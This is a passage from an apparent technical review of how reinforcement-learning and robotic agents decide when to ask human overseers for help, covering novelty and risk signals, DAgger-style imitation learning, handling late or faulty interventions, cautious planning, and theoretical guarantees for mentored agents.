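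The classifier's labels for unfamiliar states are hard to predict. In the maze, it correctly labelled the path to the goal reversible but labelled everything else irreversible, including places the agent could easily have left. The researchers point out that this mistake helped, because it kept the agent on the useful path. It also made the danger estimate behave like a novelty score. The classifier may make the opposite mistake if irreversible states first appear late in training, labelling them reversible so that the agent stays stuck without asking for help. The imagined car that jumped to safety is an example of the same overly optimistic labelling.

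### Asking when the outcome could go either way

Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, used a signal that requires no overseer during training. Their agent, HULA, asks when its return, the total reward it will collect from now on, is hard to predict. Most reinforcement learning agents already estimate the average return, Q. HULA also estimates the average squared return, M, and calculates

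Var(R) = M − Q²

M can be learned one step at a time, like Q. If the agent receives reward r and moves to state s′, where it will take action a′, the new target for M is

r² + 2γ·r·Q(s′, a′) + γ²·M(s′, a′)

This comes from squaring r + γR′, where R′ is the return from the next state. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the r in the middle term, apparently by mistake.)

Suppose an agent beside a trap gets a return of +10 half the time and −10 the other half. The mean return Q is 0 and the mean squared return M is 100, so the variance is 100 and the agent asks for guidance. On open ground, where it always gets +10, the variance is 0 and it carries on.

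The variance is also zero if the agent always falls into the trap. Singi and colleagues argue that help can change less when the agent is certain of the outcome. That is true if nobody could avoid the trap, but not if the agent's policy is consistently bad and the overseer knows a better one. HULA can also fail to ask for help in states it has never visited. If its estimates of Q and M both start at zero, as is common, the variance computed from them is zero too, and the agent goes ahead without asking.

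The experiments with HULA used small gridworlds. In two of them the floor was slippery, so the agent moved as intended only 45% of the time and otherwise in a random direction. The expert's moves never slipped, so calling for help removed the randomness, which a human adviser could rarely do. In a third gridworld, the agent saw only the 5 × 5 block of cells around it and could not tell some places apart, while the expert saw the whole map. This is closer to real advice, because the expert supplied information that the agent lacked.

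The agent compared with HULA learned when to ask for help by calling the expert during training, with a penalty for each call. Training it in the slippery worlds took about 70,000 calls. HULA made no calls during training, yet it performed about as well in a slippery world with traps, and better in the third world when both agents could make only a few calls. In a slippery world with a shortcut, the other agent did better because it had learned to head for places where it would ask for help. HULA had learned to avoid those places because it trained as if help would never come.

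HULA's estimates were also uneven. In the world with traps, it identified four of the five states with the highest variance, but in the world with the shortcut it identified only one of five. An agent allowed only a few calls for guidance could easily make them in the wrong states.

### Predicting whether help would make a difference

None of these signals reflects whether the overseer can help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to consider this as well. The robot explores tunnels and similar terrain. When it alerts its operator, the operator can place a waypoint on a map to guide it past an obstacle.

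The robot learned from records of 134 simulated missions rather than by trial and error. Its network takes the last 100 time steps and a map of nearby obstacles as input, then estimates the value of alerting the operator and of carrying on. Two further outputs predict how much progress the robot will make alone and with help. Their labels come from how much new ground the robot covered between interventions and after each one in the records. These predictions serve only as extra training tasks, which push the network to learn features relevant to deciding when to ask.

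In terms of the cost rule, predicted progress alone gives information about p, the chance of an error, and predicted progress with help gives information about r, the chance that the overseer prevents it. But the reward used in training has no fixed price per query. A time step earns 1 point if the robot covers new ground and loses 1 if it doesn't. An alert that leads to help and progress earns

1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

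where Δ is the additional area explored. Since Δ is positive, this is between 6 and 11 points, many times the reward for progress without help. The main restraint is a 1-point penalty for alerts that bring no progress or that nobody answers while the robot gets on by itself.

In simulation with skilled operators, the robot explored 232 m² on average. It explored 199 m² with a rule that alerted the operator whenever the robot had stopped or found nothing new for several seconds, and 220 m² with the same learning method but without the two extra predictions. With a simpler rule that used the predictions directly, the robot asked for help when expected progress was low without help but not with it. It explored 219 m², so learning when to ask helped beyond having the predictions.

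Jiang and colleagues then had 20 people, mostly novices, supervise a four-legged robot outdoors and check its object detections. Each person did three ten-minute sessions.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload (0 to 100) | 52 | 44 | 39 |

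Participants could also step in unprompted, so the session without alerts is a fair baseline. Compared with that session, the fixed rule was associated with about 1.6 m² of additional exploration per alert, and the learned policy with about 10 m². This is among the clearest evidence that when an agent asks for help can matter a great deal, even when it asks less often.

The study provides evidence about efficiency, though, rather than safety. The robot typically failed by getting stuck or going in circles, which a rule that waits for signs of trouble can handle. The training reward does not single out irreversible errors. After training in simulation, the robot coped with a real site, but that site had the same kinds of obstacle, so the study does not show how the policy would respond to a new kind of hazard.

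### Asking only when both signals agree

ThriftyDAgger requests help when either of its signals is high. FIPER, a system by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its policy is also uncertain what to do. It measures unfamiliarity with random network distillation, and uncertainty by sampling a batch of possible action sequences and calculating their entropy. Variance would be misleading here because it is high when the robot could pass an obstacle cleanly on either the left or the right, even if the policy isn't really uncertain.

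Both scores add up over a short window, so one odd image doesn't set off an alarm. With the same thresholds, Römer and colleagues compared the two ways of combining the signals:

| Alarm when | Failed runs caught | Successful runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | 91% | 65% |
| Either score is high | 100% | 5% |

Suppose 10 of 100 runs will fail. Raising an alarm only when both signals are present catches about 9 of them, with about 32 false alarms. Raising one when either is present catches all 10, with about 86 false alarms. Catching the last failure adds about 54 false alarms (about 60 per extra failure caught, before rounding), which is worthwhile only if a failure is very harmful. Römer and colleagues likewise suggest the more sensitive rule where a failure could endanger people.

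An agent that asks for help only when the state is unfamiliar and its policy is uncertain won't pause for new wallpaper, provided the policy is still confident about the right action. But it also won't pause at the top of a familiar staircase, because a familiar state can't trigger an alarm however dangerous it is. Even in an unfamiliar state, the agent won't ask for help if its policy is confident but wrong.

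To make the novelty score more relevant, *RAFAIL* (2026) applies random network distillation to a learned description of the relationships that matter for a task, instead of to the whole scene. Training gives two demonstrations similar descriptions if the relationship is the same at the same stage of the task, so a different background should affect the score less.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EqC*, look for signs of failure in how the robot produces an action. Their policy starts with a random action and refines it in steps, guided by a learned score called energy. The demonstrations determine how the energy should change over these steps. If the actual changes differ from this pattern several times in a row, an expert takes over. In simulated tasks, the signal caught 78% of failures and raised false alarms on 8.5% of successful runs. An earlier method based on the policy's training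 error caught 61% of failures, with false alarms on 10% of successful runs.

Zhang and colleagues then used the signal to decide when an expert should step in and teach a real two-armed robot to stack blocks. After 30 lessons, the robot's success rate without help rose from zero to 97%. When a skilled person watched the robot and chose when to step in instead, the rate reached 58%. As with ThriftyDAgger, the robot learned more when it requested help itself than when a human decided when to intervene, but this does not show that its requests were also better at preventing accidents.

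### What each signal needs in advance

A danger signal learned from accidents can't prevent the first one. This matters less when the accidents happen in a simulator or laboratory, where they do little harm, but those settings only include hazards that someone thought to put there.

| Signal | What it needs beforehand | First encounter with a new hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Examples of familiar states | The agent asks if the score registers the difference |
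| Novelty or low chance of success | Demonstrations, plus attempts with known outcomes | The agent asks because of novelty |
| Irreversibility | Accidents, labels and resets | The agent asks too late or not at all |
| Variance of the return | Many training runs, including bad ones | The agent may not ask |
| Progress alone and with help | Records of past missions and interventions | The agent asks if the hazard resembles recorded ones |
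| Novelty and doubt about the action | 10 to 50 successful runs | The agent asks if its policy is also unsure |

The difference is clear in "Heaven or Hell", where the agent makes only one choice. Before making it, the agent has no failures to learn from, no record of help and no past returns to compare. Any estimate of risk, irreversibility or variance would come only from the network's initial weights, so only novelty gives the agent a reason to ask for guidance.

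Once an agent has passed the stairs many times, they are no longer novel enough to trigger a request for help, but by then its risk estimate can draw on near misses and varied outcomes. When errors are irreversible, this favours combining novelty and risk as ThriftyDAgger does, because each signal covers states where the other is weak. However, the agent will keep asking about wallpaper until it learns, from varied training or the overseer's answers, that wallpaper doesn't matter.

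## What the overseer does and what the agent learns from it

An agent stops asking about harmless unfamiliar details, such as new wallpaper, only if the overseer's answers update its policy or its record of what is familiar. Answers vary widely in how much the agent learns from them and how much skill the overseer needs to give them.

### Four forms of answer

| Answer | What the overseer has to do | What the agent can record |
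|---|---|---|
| Approval or veto | Judge one proposed action | Whether that action is acceptable in this state |
| Choice between candidates | Compare the actions on offer | Which of them is better |
| Demonstration | Know a good action and supply it | A state paired with an action to copy |
| Takeover | Control the agent until the trouble is over | A run of states and actions, including the recovery |

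Judging an action is usually easier than supplying one. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) used a trained program as the expert for experiments with a simulated humanoid robot because the robot was too difficult for people to control. A person might still have been able to veto a step that would make the robot fall.

A veto teaches the agent less than a demonstration does. Suppose one of eight actions is right and the agent has no idea which. Proposing them one at a time takes more than four questions on average, whereas a demonstration takes one. This difference disappears when seven of the eight actions are safe and the overseer only has to block the eighth. Letting the overseer choose between candidate actions, as in Parenting, helps only if at least one candidate is acceptable or the overseer can reject them all.

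A demonstrated action may also be more exact than the overseer intended. If a person nudges a robot's arm to the left, many positions further left may be equally good. *CLIC*, a method from *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025), therefore uses a correction to define a set of good actions and trains the policy to choose from that set. It matched the best existing methods when corrections were accurate and performed much better when they were noisy or partial.

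When an overseer takes over, the agent can also learn from the steps before the takeover. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) model when a person would intervene, so the agent can treat a lack of intervention as evidence that its action was acceptable. This requires an overseer who watches all the time. If the agent calls its overseer only for queries, the lack of intervention between queries is not evidence about its actions.

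### Why perfect demonstrations are not enough

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, in which an expert performs the task and the agent trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each state. The expert rarely gets into trouble, so the data contain few examples of how to recover from it.

Suppose a cloned driving policy makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps while it is on the expert's usual path. One mistake takes it to the edge of the road, where the expert never drove, and it doesn't know how to return. Over 100 steps, this agent spends about five steps off course on average. An agent with the same error rate that recovered immediately would spend 0.1. For an error rate ε and a run of T steps, the two totals are roughly

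εT²/2 without recovery, and εT with recovery

as long as εT is small. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the first total but only doubles the second.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in 2011 to close this gap. The agent runs its current policy, the expert gives the right action for each state the agent reached, and the agent adds these labels to its earlier data and trains again on all of it. After several rounds, the data cover the edge of the road because the agent has been there. The method can reduce the growth in error from quadratic to linear, but *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that the bound assumes the policy can achieve a low error on the states it visits. The bound does not guarantee good performance from a finite amount of data.

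DAgger solves a problem of learning, not of safety. The agent mostly carries out its own actions while it collects data, so a label for a state just before a crash doesn't prevent the crash. Later versions let the expert act as well:

- SafeDAgger (2016) trains a second network to predict when the agent's action will differ too much from the expert's, and the expert takes over in those states.
- EnsembleDAgger (2019) also uses disagreement among several copies of the policy, so unfamiliarity can trigger a takeover too.
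- HG-DAgger (2019) leaves the decision to a human, who watches the agent and can take control at any time.

ThriftyDAgger later combined unfamiliarity with the risk of failure.

### Learning when the expert would disagree

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, object that an agent with a fixed uncertainty threshold can keep asking about states it has already mastered. Their method, AIM, learns to predict disagreement with the expert. It starts with one or two runs in which the expert watches and intervenes. A network Q then learns from the recorded expert actions a_h by reducing the loss

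(Q(s, a_h) + 1)² + D · (Q(s, a) − 1)²

where a is the agent's present choice, and D is 1 if that choice differs from the expert's by more than a tolerance and 0 otherwise. The expert's actions therefore score near −1 and clear disagreements near +1. A further loss passes high scores back to the states that led to a disagreement, so the agent can ask before it reaches the difficult spot. Without that loss, the success rate in a driving simulator fell from 82% to 57%.

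Cai and colleagues compared AIM with older methods in the simulator and in a gridworld of four rooms with doors. Each method could use at most 2,000 steps of the expert's time, including time spent watching in the case of HG-DAgger. The success rates are for agents acting alone after training.

| Method | Expert actions, driving | Success, driving | Expert actions, four rooms | Success, four rooms |
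|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 2,000 | 33% | 2,000 | 1% |
| HG-DAgger | 900 | 61% | 200 | 20% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 2,000 | 60% | 2,000 | 38% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 58% | 2,000 | 42% |
| AIM | 1,900 | 82% | 400 | 63% |

The top two rows are good evidence that learning from the agent's own path helps. In the driving task, HG-DAgger used fewer than half as many expert actions as behaviour cloning and nearly doubled the success rate. AIM almost matched the expert's 84% success rate.

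However, the expert was a trained network, and Cai and colleagues assume that it always behaves correctly. They also report the best version of each agent from each of five training runs, which makes all the methods look better.

An AIM agent requests help when Q exceeds the 95th percentile of scores for states in its own record. Because this threshold is a moving percentile, the agent would keep requesting help on about 5% of steps if its surroundings stayed the same. In a test with traffic cones and a roadblock, the AIM agent requested help only near the obstacles, while the ThriftyDAgger agent did so along the whole stretch. This selectivity is efficient for hazards like those in the record, but AIM has no separate measure of novelty, so nothing ensures that Q is high for a kind of obstacle the agent has never met.

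### Handing control back

Once an expert has taken over, someone has to decide when the agent is ready to continue. In HG-DAgger the human decides. In AIM, the agent keeps proposing actions while the expert drives, and takes control back when

‖a − a_h‖² ≤ ε

If the expert steers at −0.6 and accelerates at 0.1, while the agent would steer at −0.5 and accelerate at 0.2, the squared difference between their actions is 0.02. After the first runs, AIM sets ε to the average squared difference on the expert's recorded states, so an agent that starts out worse gets a larger ε, which is easier to meet.

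Agreement on one step is also weak evidence of competence. On a short straight between two bends, almost any policy agrees with the expert, so the agent could regain control just before the second bend. Requiring agreement over several steps would make this less likely but take more of the expert's time. ThriftyDAgger also requires a low estimated risk before returning control, which helps if the estimate covers enough future steps.

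### Pausing at speed

Because a vehicle keeps moving while it waits for an answer, it may have to brake before it asks. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s when an unfamiliar object appears 100 metres ahead, and its overseer needs five seconds to respond. If the car asks without slowing down, it hits the object after 3.3 seconds, before the overseer responds. Braking at 6 m/s² before asking would stop it with 25 metres to spare. An aircraft cannot stop, so it needs a safe way to keep moving, such as circling.

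People can be late to intervene even when they are already watching the agent. Zhu and colleagues had human experts supervise a simulated car on a highway, at a roundabout and at an intersection. The experts sometimes reacted too slowly or waited to see whether the car would recover, and some took control too late to prevent a crash.

The agent also learns less from late takeovers. If the expert steps in just before a robot hits a tree, the agent learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path. Zhu and colleagues tested this with the simulated humanoid, using equal amounts of data from a programmed expert. The agent's average reward was 4,165 after prompt interventions, 3,714 after moderate delays and 3,343 after long delays. Episodes ended early about three times as often with long delays as with prompt interventions.

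To account for late interventions, a method called LfDI asks experts to rate how late they stepped in, on a four-point scale from a minor mistake to a crash they could not prevent. The agent compares stretches of driving that led to an intervention with stretches that did not, and learns to penalize the actions that probably caused the trouble. On the highway, 34% of LfDI's runs ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. An agent that asks for help as soon as a state looks unfamiliar could avoid some of the delay, because the overseer would not have to notice the problem unprompted.

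### How people actually correct a robot

Most methods assume that a person intervenes because the robot's latest action was bad, and then demonstrates a good one. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested both assumptions with eight people who supervised simulated robot arms in three tasks. People controlled about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps in the 24 runs.

People took over after the robot's progress had stalled or reversed for a while. The quality of its latest action was nearly the same whether or not they intervened, so an agent that treats the last action before a takeover as the mistake will often be wrong.

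The corrections were also worse than full demonstrations by the same kind of person and worse than a reference policy trained for the task. They often differed from what the robot eventually learned to do, even though people and the final policies both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. Some of the differences were in method, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. An agent that copies both methods may hesitate between them.

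Teegavarapu and colleagues propose treating a correction as a hint about what to try. Their agent, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus to the reward for each step under human control. It needs two separate value estimates to do this safely. The task estimate includes only real rewards, while the optimistic estimate is

real reward + bonus + γ · (task estimate of the next state)

With one estimate, a bonus of 0.5 and a γ of 0.99, the step just before a takeover would be credited with up to 0.495 of the 0.5 bonus. The agent would learn that getting into trouble is rewarded, because a rescue follows. With two estimates, the bonus is credited only to the corrective action.

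The agent still trains partly by copying the corrections, but with a small weight. As it improves and needs fewer corrections, the bonus matters less. In a bag-packing task with a two-armed robot, Q-OIL completed 50% of 30 attempts, while the same learning method without the bonus completed none. In a pouring task with only ten attempts per method, the success rates were 70% with the bonus and 30% without it.

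*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) tries to infer from faulty demonstrations what the person meant to do, on the assumption that mistakes make a simple policy look more complicated than it is. This works when the overseer slips, but not when the overseer believes that a fatal action is safe.

### Five ways to use an imperfect expert

*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, May 2026) compares five ways of using an expert under the same conditions. All five use soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm in which one network chooses actions and others, called critics, estimate their value. The experts were hand-built controllers that the agent could consult at every step, so the comparison covers how the agent uses the expert's answers, not when it asks for them.

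- IBRL takes the expert's action or its own, whichever has the higher estimated value.
- JSRL with a curriculum lets the expert begin each episode and hands over earlier and earlier as training goes on.
- JSRL with a warm start lets the expert act for the first part of training and then never again.
- Residual SAC adds a limited correction to the expert's action.
- EDGE chooses between the two actions at random, with a higher probability for the one that looks better on a cautious estimate.

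The table gives the average total reward per episode after a million training steps, excluding the best and worst quarters of 50 to 100 runs. The expert's score is a plain average over 16 to 20 runs.

| Method | Circling aircraft | Running robot | Glass furnace | Four water tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 4,766 | 291 | 4,315 | 246 |
| SAC, no expert | −6,099 | 667 | 5,406 | 243 |
| EDGE | 9,409 | 751 | 5,416 | 243 |
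| IBRL | 9,536 | 814 | 5,413 | 239 |
| JSRL, warm start | 9,651 | 774 | 5,409 | 237 |
| JSRL, curriculum | 9,291 | 818 | 5,405 | 239 |
| Residual SAC | 3,211 | 739 | 5,424 | 250 |

An expert made a huge difference for the aircraft, which can crash, even though the expert flew it badly. It made almost none for the tanks and the furnace. (Berthelot and colleagues write that no method beat the expert on the furnace, but their own figures put all five about 25% above it.)

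Berthelot and colleagues identify three ways the methods fail. In one, IBRL's critics can develop a blind spot. When the expert's action looks better, the agent always takes it, so it gets no new data about its own action but keeps training its policy on the critics' estimates for its own action. In a separate test on the tanks, IBRL scored 239.7 and SAC without an expert scored 244.0 (p = 0.031). The effect is small and did not appear on the furnace, so they expect it only where the expert is at least 90% as good as an agent trained alone.

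Residual SAC fails when the expert is too poor for a limited correction to fix. On the aircraft, it scored about a third of what the other four methods did, and less than the expert. When the expert is good, the same limit helps because the agent performs well from its first step.

The warm start fails when the expert is badly tuned during training, because the agent fills its memory with bad examples and cannot consult the expert later. Berthelot and colleagues disturbed the aircraft controller's settings and trained the agents for 300,000 steps. The warm-start agent, which had scored highest with the normal expert, scored −6,590. EDGE did better at −4,745, but that was still far below the roughly 6,230 it reached in the same number of steps with the normal expert.

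They also disturbed the trained agents by shifting the expert's actions or adding noise to the agent's observations. Only Residual SAC then kept a positive score on the aircraft. No single method coped best with both a badly tuned expert and disturbances after training.

EDGE shows one way to decide how far to trust an answer. Several critics estimate the value of each action, and the agent scores it as

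lowest estimate − κ · (highest estimate − lowest estimate)

where κ sets the degree of caution. Suppose the estimates run from 8 to 10 for the expert's action and from 7 to 13 for the agent's own. With κ at 1, the scores are 6 and 1, so the agent favours the expert although its own action has the higher midpoint. On the aircraft, simply picking the action with the higher of the two lowest estimates scored 2,293 after 300,000 steps. Adding the penalty for disagreement raised this to 5,468, and choosing at random without the penalty raised it to 6,109.

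### When the agent believes every answer

An agent that copies every answer cannot reliably do better than its overseer. If getting an answer also makes a state count as familiar, a wrong answer does further harm by making the agent less likely to ask again in that state.

Suppose an overseer gives the wrong one of two possible answers 5% of the time, and the agent faces 200 kinds of state. If the agent asks once about each, it learns the wrong action in about ten of them. If it asks until two answers agree, it learns the wrong action in one or two, but needs about 419 queries instead of 200. Avoiding each error takes about 26 extra queries, which is worthwhile if the error could be fatal. But this assumes the overseer's mistakes are independent. An overseer who misunderstands a hazard will give the same wrong answer every time, and asking again will only make the agent more confident in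 it.

A reinforcement learning agent can also check advice against the reward that follows. EDGE records the action it took and what happened, and never assumes that the expert's action is correct, so it can learn to perform better than a mediocre expert. This check comes too late to prevent an irreversible error, so an agent has to rely most on its overseer when testing the advice could cause one. In those situations, a second overseer or a veto by an independent safety system would be more useful than more experience.

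### When nobody answers

The simplest response to an unanswered query is to keep still. This suits a household robot in a strange room, but not a car in moving traffic. A designer can instead program a safe routine, such as slowing down and pulling over, if someone has worked out in advance what will be safe. If neither option works, the agent can consider what might plausibly go wrong and choose the action with the least bad outcome.

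Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, trained agents to ask for help in unfamiliar states without telling them which actions were safe. In the first task, an agent sees a handwritten digit and earns 1 for naming it correctly or 0 for a mistake. It can also choose a "help" action, which always earns 0.25. The researchers then showed it pictures of clothing and letters.

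The method trains 2,000 networks on the familiar digits to predict rewards. Their predictions match for the help action but may differ for each label the agent could give a boot. The algorithm repeatedly draws N of these networks, finds the k under which the policy does worst, and adjusts the policy to do better under those. Suppose five networks predict rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 for calling the boot a 9. An ordinary agent makes this guess because the average prediction, 0.4, is higher than the reward for help. An agent that prepares for the worst one in five asks for help instead, since the lowest prediction is 0.

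An ordinary agent asked for help with less than 2% of clothing pictures. The most cautious agent, which used the worst of 20 networks, asked for help with 89% of clothing and 68% of letters when it planned for each picture separately. It asked for help with only 2% of familiar digits. The letters it didn't ask about, such as "o" and "s", tended to look like digits.

The rate for clothing fell to 29% when the agent planned for all the pictures together. In that case, the algorithm picked the networks that were worst on average, and these could still give overly optimistic estimates for a particular boot. An agent that pauses in one state is more like an agent that plans for each picture separately, but it needs enough time to compute a new policy there.

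In another task, the agent sometimes had to act without help, and a signal showed whether help was available. Correctly naming a 9 earned 10 points, while wrongly guessing 9 brought a penalty of about 1.2. For 0, the reward was 1 and the penalty about 0.2. When shown clothing, the cautious agents often asked for help if it was available. If it wasn't, they never asked and instead guessed lower numbers, which carried smaller penalties, although nobody had told them that this was the cautious choice.

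In a driving gridworld, agents trained with obstacles only in the ditches, then encountered obstacles on the road. Ordinary agents drove at full speed almost all the time. More cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, because some of the networks had generalised the collision penalty from the ditch to the road.

This kind of caution depends on experience. In a version of the digit task with slightly noisy rewards, agents trained on 1% of the digits did not become more cautious as the algorithm put more weight on the worst case. The networks had too little training data for their predictions to agree that help was a safe choice. The method also assumes that the agent has an exact model of how its actions change the world, so it cannot yet deal with the invisible ice on a familiar-looking road. Mohammedalamen and colleagues regard the method as an addition to human judgement,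 not a replacement.

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) presents CARL, a method for acting when the effects of actions are unknown. The agent first trains in many harmless environments, for instance with simulated cars of different widths. An ensemble of models learns to predict what each action might do when the width is unknown. In the new environment, the agent predicts many possible outcomes for each plan, carries out the first action of the best plan, and updates its predictions from the result.

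One version of CARL ranks plans by the average of the worst half of their imagined rewards. Suppose plan A leads to rewards of 10, 10, 10 and −20, and plan B always leads to 2. The overall averages are 2.5 and 2, so an ordinary agent chooses A. The averages of the worst halves are −5 and 2, so the cautious agent chooses B. The other version estimates the danger directly and ranks plans by

expected reward − λ · (predicted risk of catastrophe)

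where λ sets how heavily risk counts. It needs labels from practice that show which states are catastrophic.

The version with danger labels did much better. The cars used in training were up to 0.1 units wide, and the widest test car was 0.2. Only this version got that car round the corner, by taking it slowly and wide. Nearly all the other methods hit the edge of the road on almost every attempt. On a running robot with a disabled front foot, it scored about 1,400, compared with nearly 1,200 for the same kind of model without caution and 750 for the version that used only rewards. When a robot hand had to rotate two balls, the reward-only version dropped them more often than the agent without caution.

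Even with the labels, caution slightly lowered rewards in familiar conditions, both with the car and with a cart that had to balance a pole. When the pole was much longer than in training, almost every attempt still ended in a fall, and caution only delayed it.

An agent could use a policy like this while it waits for the overseer, for example by driving slowly, which would reduce the harm from slow or missing answers. But the worst plausible case includes only dangers that at least one model predicts. If the driving agent had never hit anything in a ditch, no model would have had a basis for predicting a penalty on the road. In "Heaven or Hell", the worst case is the same for both actions, so caution doesn't favor either one.

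## What can be proved about asking in unfamiliar states

An agent cannot choose between two untried actions through caution alone, but a mentor who knows what they lead to can tell it which to take. Theorists have proved in several settings that an agent with a mentor can do nearly as well as the mentor while the rate at which it asks for help falls towards zero. Each proof needs strong assumptions about the world, the mentor or both.

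### Learners that may not be wrong

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, studied a learner that may answer "I don't know" but may not make mistakes. An unknown rule gives each input an output, and the learner starts with a set of candidate rules that includes the true one. At each step an adversary, an imagined opponent who makes the task as hard as possible, picks an input. The learner must either predict the output to within a small margin or say "I don't know", in which case it sees the output. A single prediction outside that margin makes the whole run a failure. The chance of failure must stay below a chosen limit, and the number of "I don't know" answers below a fixed bound, however long the run lasts.

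If there are finitely many candidates and no noise, the learner can predict when all the remaining candidates agree and ask when they disagree. Each answer rules out at least one candidate, so with N candidates it asks at most N − 1 times. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a second regular is there to keep the peace. Ten regulars make 90 possible pairs, so the learner needs at most 89 answers. A learner that memorized the outcome for each group of guests separately could need 1,024.

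Never being wrong can require many questions, though. Suppose the output is "yes" only when certain features out of n are all present. A learner that is allowed mistakes can guess "no" whenever it is unsure and will make at most n + 1 of them, while one that must never be wrong can need on the order of 2^(n/2) answers. With 40 features, that means at most 41 mistakes or about a million questions. When outcomes are random, the learner needs even more answers, because it has to see the same situation many times. To estimate a biased coin's probability of heads to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, it needs about 184 tosses, and about 18,400 to get within 0.01.

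Li and colleagues were concerned with exploration rather than safety. The algorithms they generalize treat "unknown" places as worth visiting. The agent in their route-finding example provisionally assumes that a road of unknown cost has zero cost, so it takes that road. An agent with an overseer can use the same learner but ask for guidance instead of exploring. However, the guarantee holds only if the true rule is among the candidates. If it isn't, the learner still asks a limited number of times, but its confident predictions may be wrong. Li and colleagues leave that case as an open problem.

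### An adviser who never enters a trap

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proved a guarantee for an agent in a world with traps, which are states that permanently reduce the reward it can get after entering them. At any step the agent can delegate, which means an adviser picks the action while the agent watches. The world has finitely many states and actions. The agent starts with N hypotheses, one of them true, each describing how the world works and how the adviser behaves. The adviser never takes an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it takes the best long-term action with probability above some small p.

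The adviser's habits give the agent a test of safety. If the adviser might take an action in the present state, that action can't lead into a trap. The agent uses this test as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the adviser would never take that action here. If so, it delegates.
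3. After each step, it updates its beliefs and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

The agent therefore delegates when its hypotheses disagree about the adviser, so watching the adviser is informative. Each delegation yields, on average, information at least proportional to ηp. The agent starts with only ln N of uncertainty, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N / (ηp).

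This bound grows faster with N than its log N term suggests, because η has to shrink as N grows. The agent may discard the true hypothesis, with a probability of up to η(N − 1), and could then walk into a trap. With 10 hypotheses, an η of 0.001 and a p of 0.1, that probability is at most 0.9%, and the bound is about 23,000 delegations, ignoring constants. With 1,000 hypotheses, the agent needs an η of 0.00001 to keep the risk at about 1%, and the bound rises to about 7 million.

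The bound on delegations grows slowly with the agent's planning horizon. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead and adjusts η to match, this bound grows tenfold and the bound on average regret falls to a tenth. Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy rather than the adviser's. An adviser who picks safe actions at random may earn little reward, but the agent can learn from the adviser which actions are safe and work out itself which is best.

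### A pessimist that respects precedent

The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) considers infinite lists of world-models and mentor-models instead of finite ones. The world-models can include every world that a computer could simulate. What happens next can depend on the whole history, so no state has to repeat.

The agent ranks the world-models by the probability it assigns them and takes them from the top until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95. It then looks for the policy whose worst result across those models is best.

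To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world-model and one mentor-model from its beliefs and computes what that mentor would earn in that world. It asks for guidance when the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if its worst case is 0.4, the sampled mentor would earn 0.9, and the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the agent has a 25% chance of asking. It always asks when every policy has a worst case of zero.

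Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, though the mentor may. For any event in a very broad class, the agent's list of models includes one that behaves exactly like the true world until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. No evidence from before the event can favour the true world over this model. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent prepares for, so any action that would cause the event has a worst case of zero reward. The agent then prefers another action or, if there is none, asks the mentor, as it does in "Heaven or Hell", where opening either door would be unprecedented.

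The designer never has to describe the event, which is the attraction of this result, but the agent may need extreme pessimism. The chance that it breaks a given precedent is at most

(1 − β) / w

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the twin world. If w is one in a million, keeping the chance to 1% takes a β of 0.99999999. The theorem also treats good and bad events alike. An agent that won't cause a new kind of disaster also won't be the first to do something new and useful, however harmless.

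The agent can still outperform its mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, both actions have a precedent, and the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time. More generally, Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, the value of the agent's policy is at least as high as the mentor's and the probability of asking falls to zero. Neither result gives a figure for any finite number of steps, and the agent requires too much computation to be practical unless the list of models is very simple.

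Cohen and Hutter also give a reason to have the mentor act rather than approve the agent's proposals. A mentor might approve a complicated sequence of actions without recognizing that it ends in disaster, but would be unlikely to take the same actions unprompted.

### Why asking rarely can be fatal

In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues dispense with Bayesian beliefs because they are often too hard to compute. They treat the payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) for taking action y_t in state x_t as the chance of getting through step t without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of surviving the whole run is then a product:

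μ₁(x₁, y₁) · μ₂(x₂, y₂) · … · μ_T(x_T, y_T)

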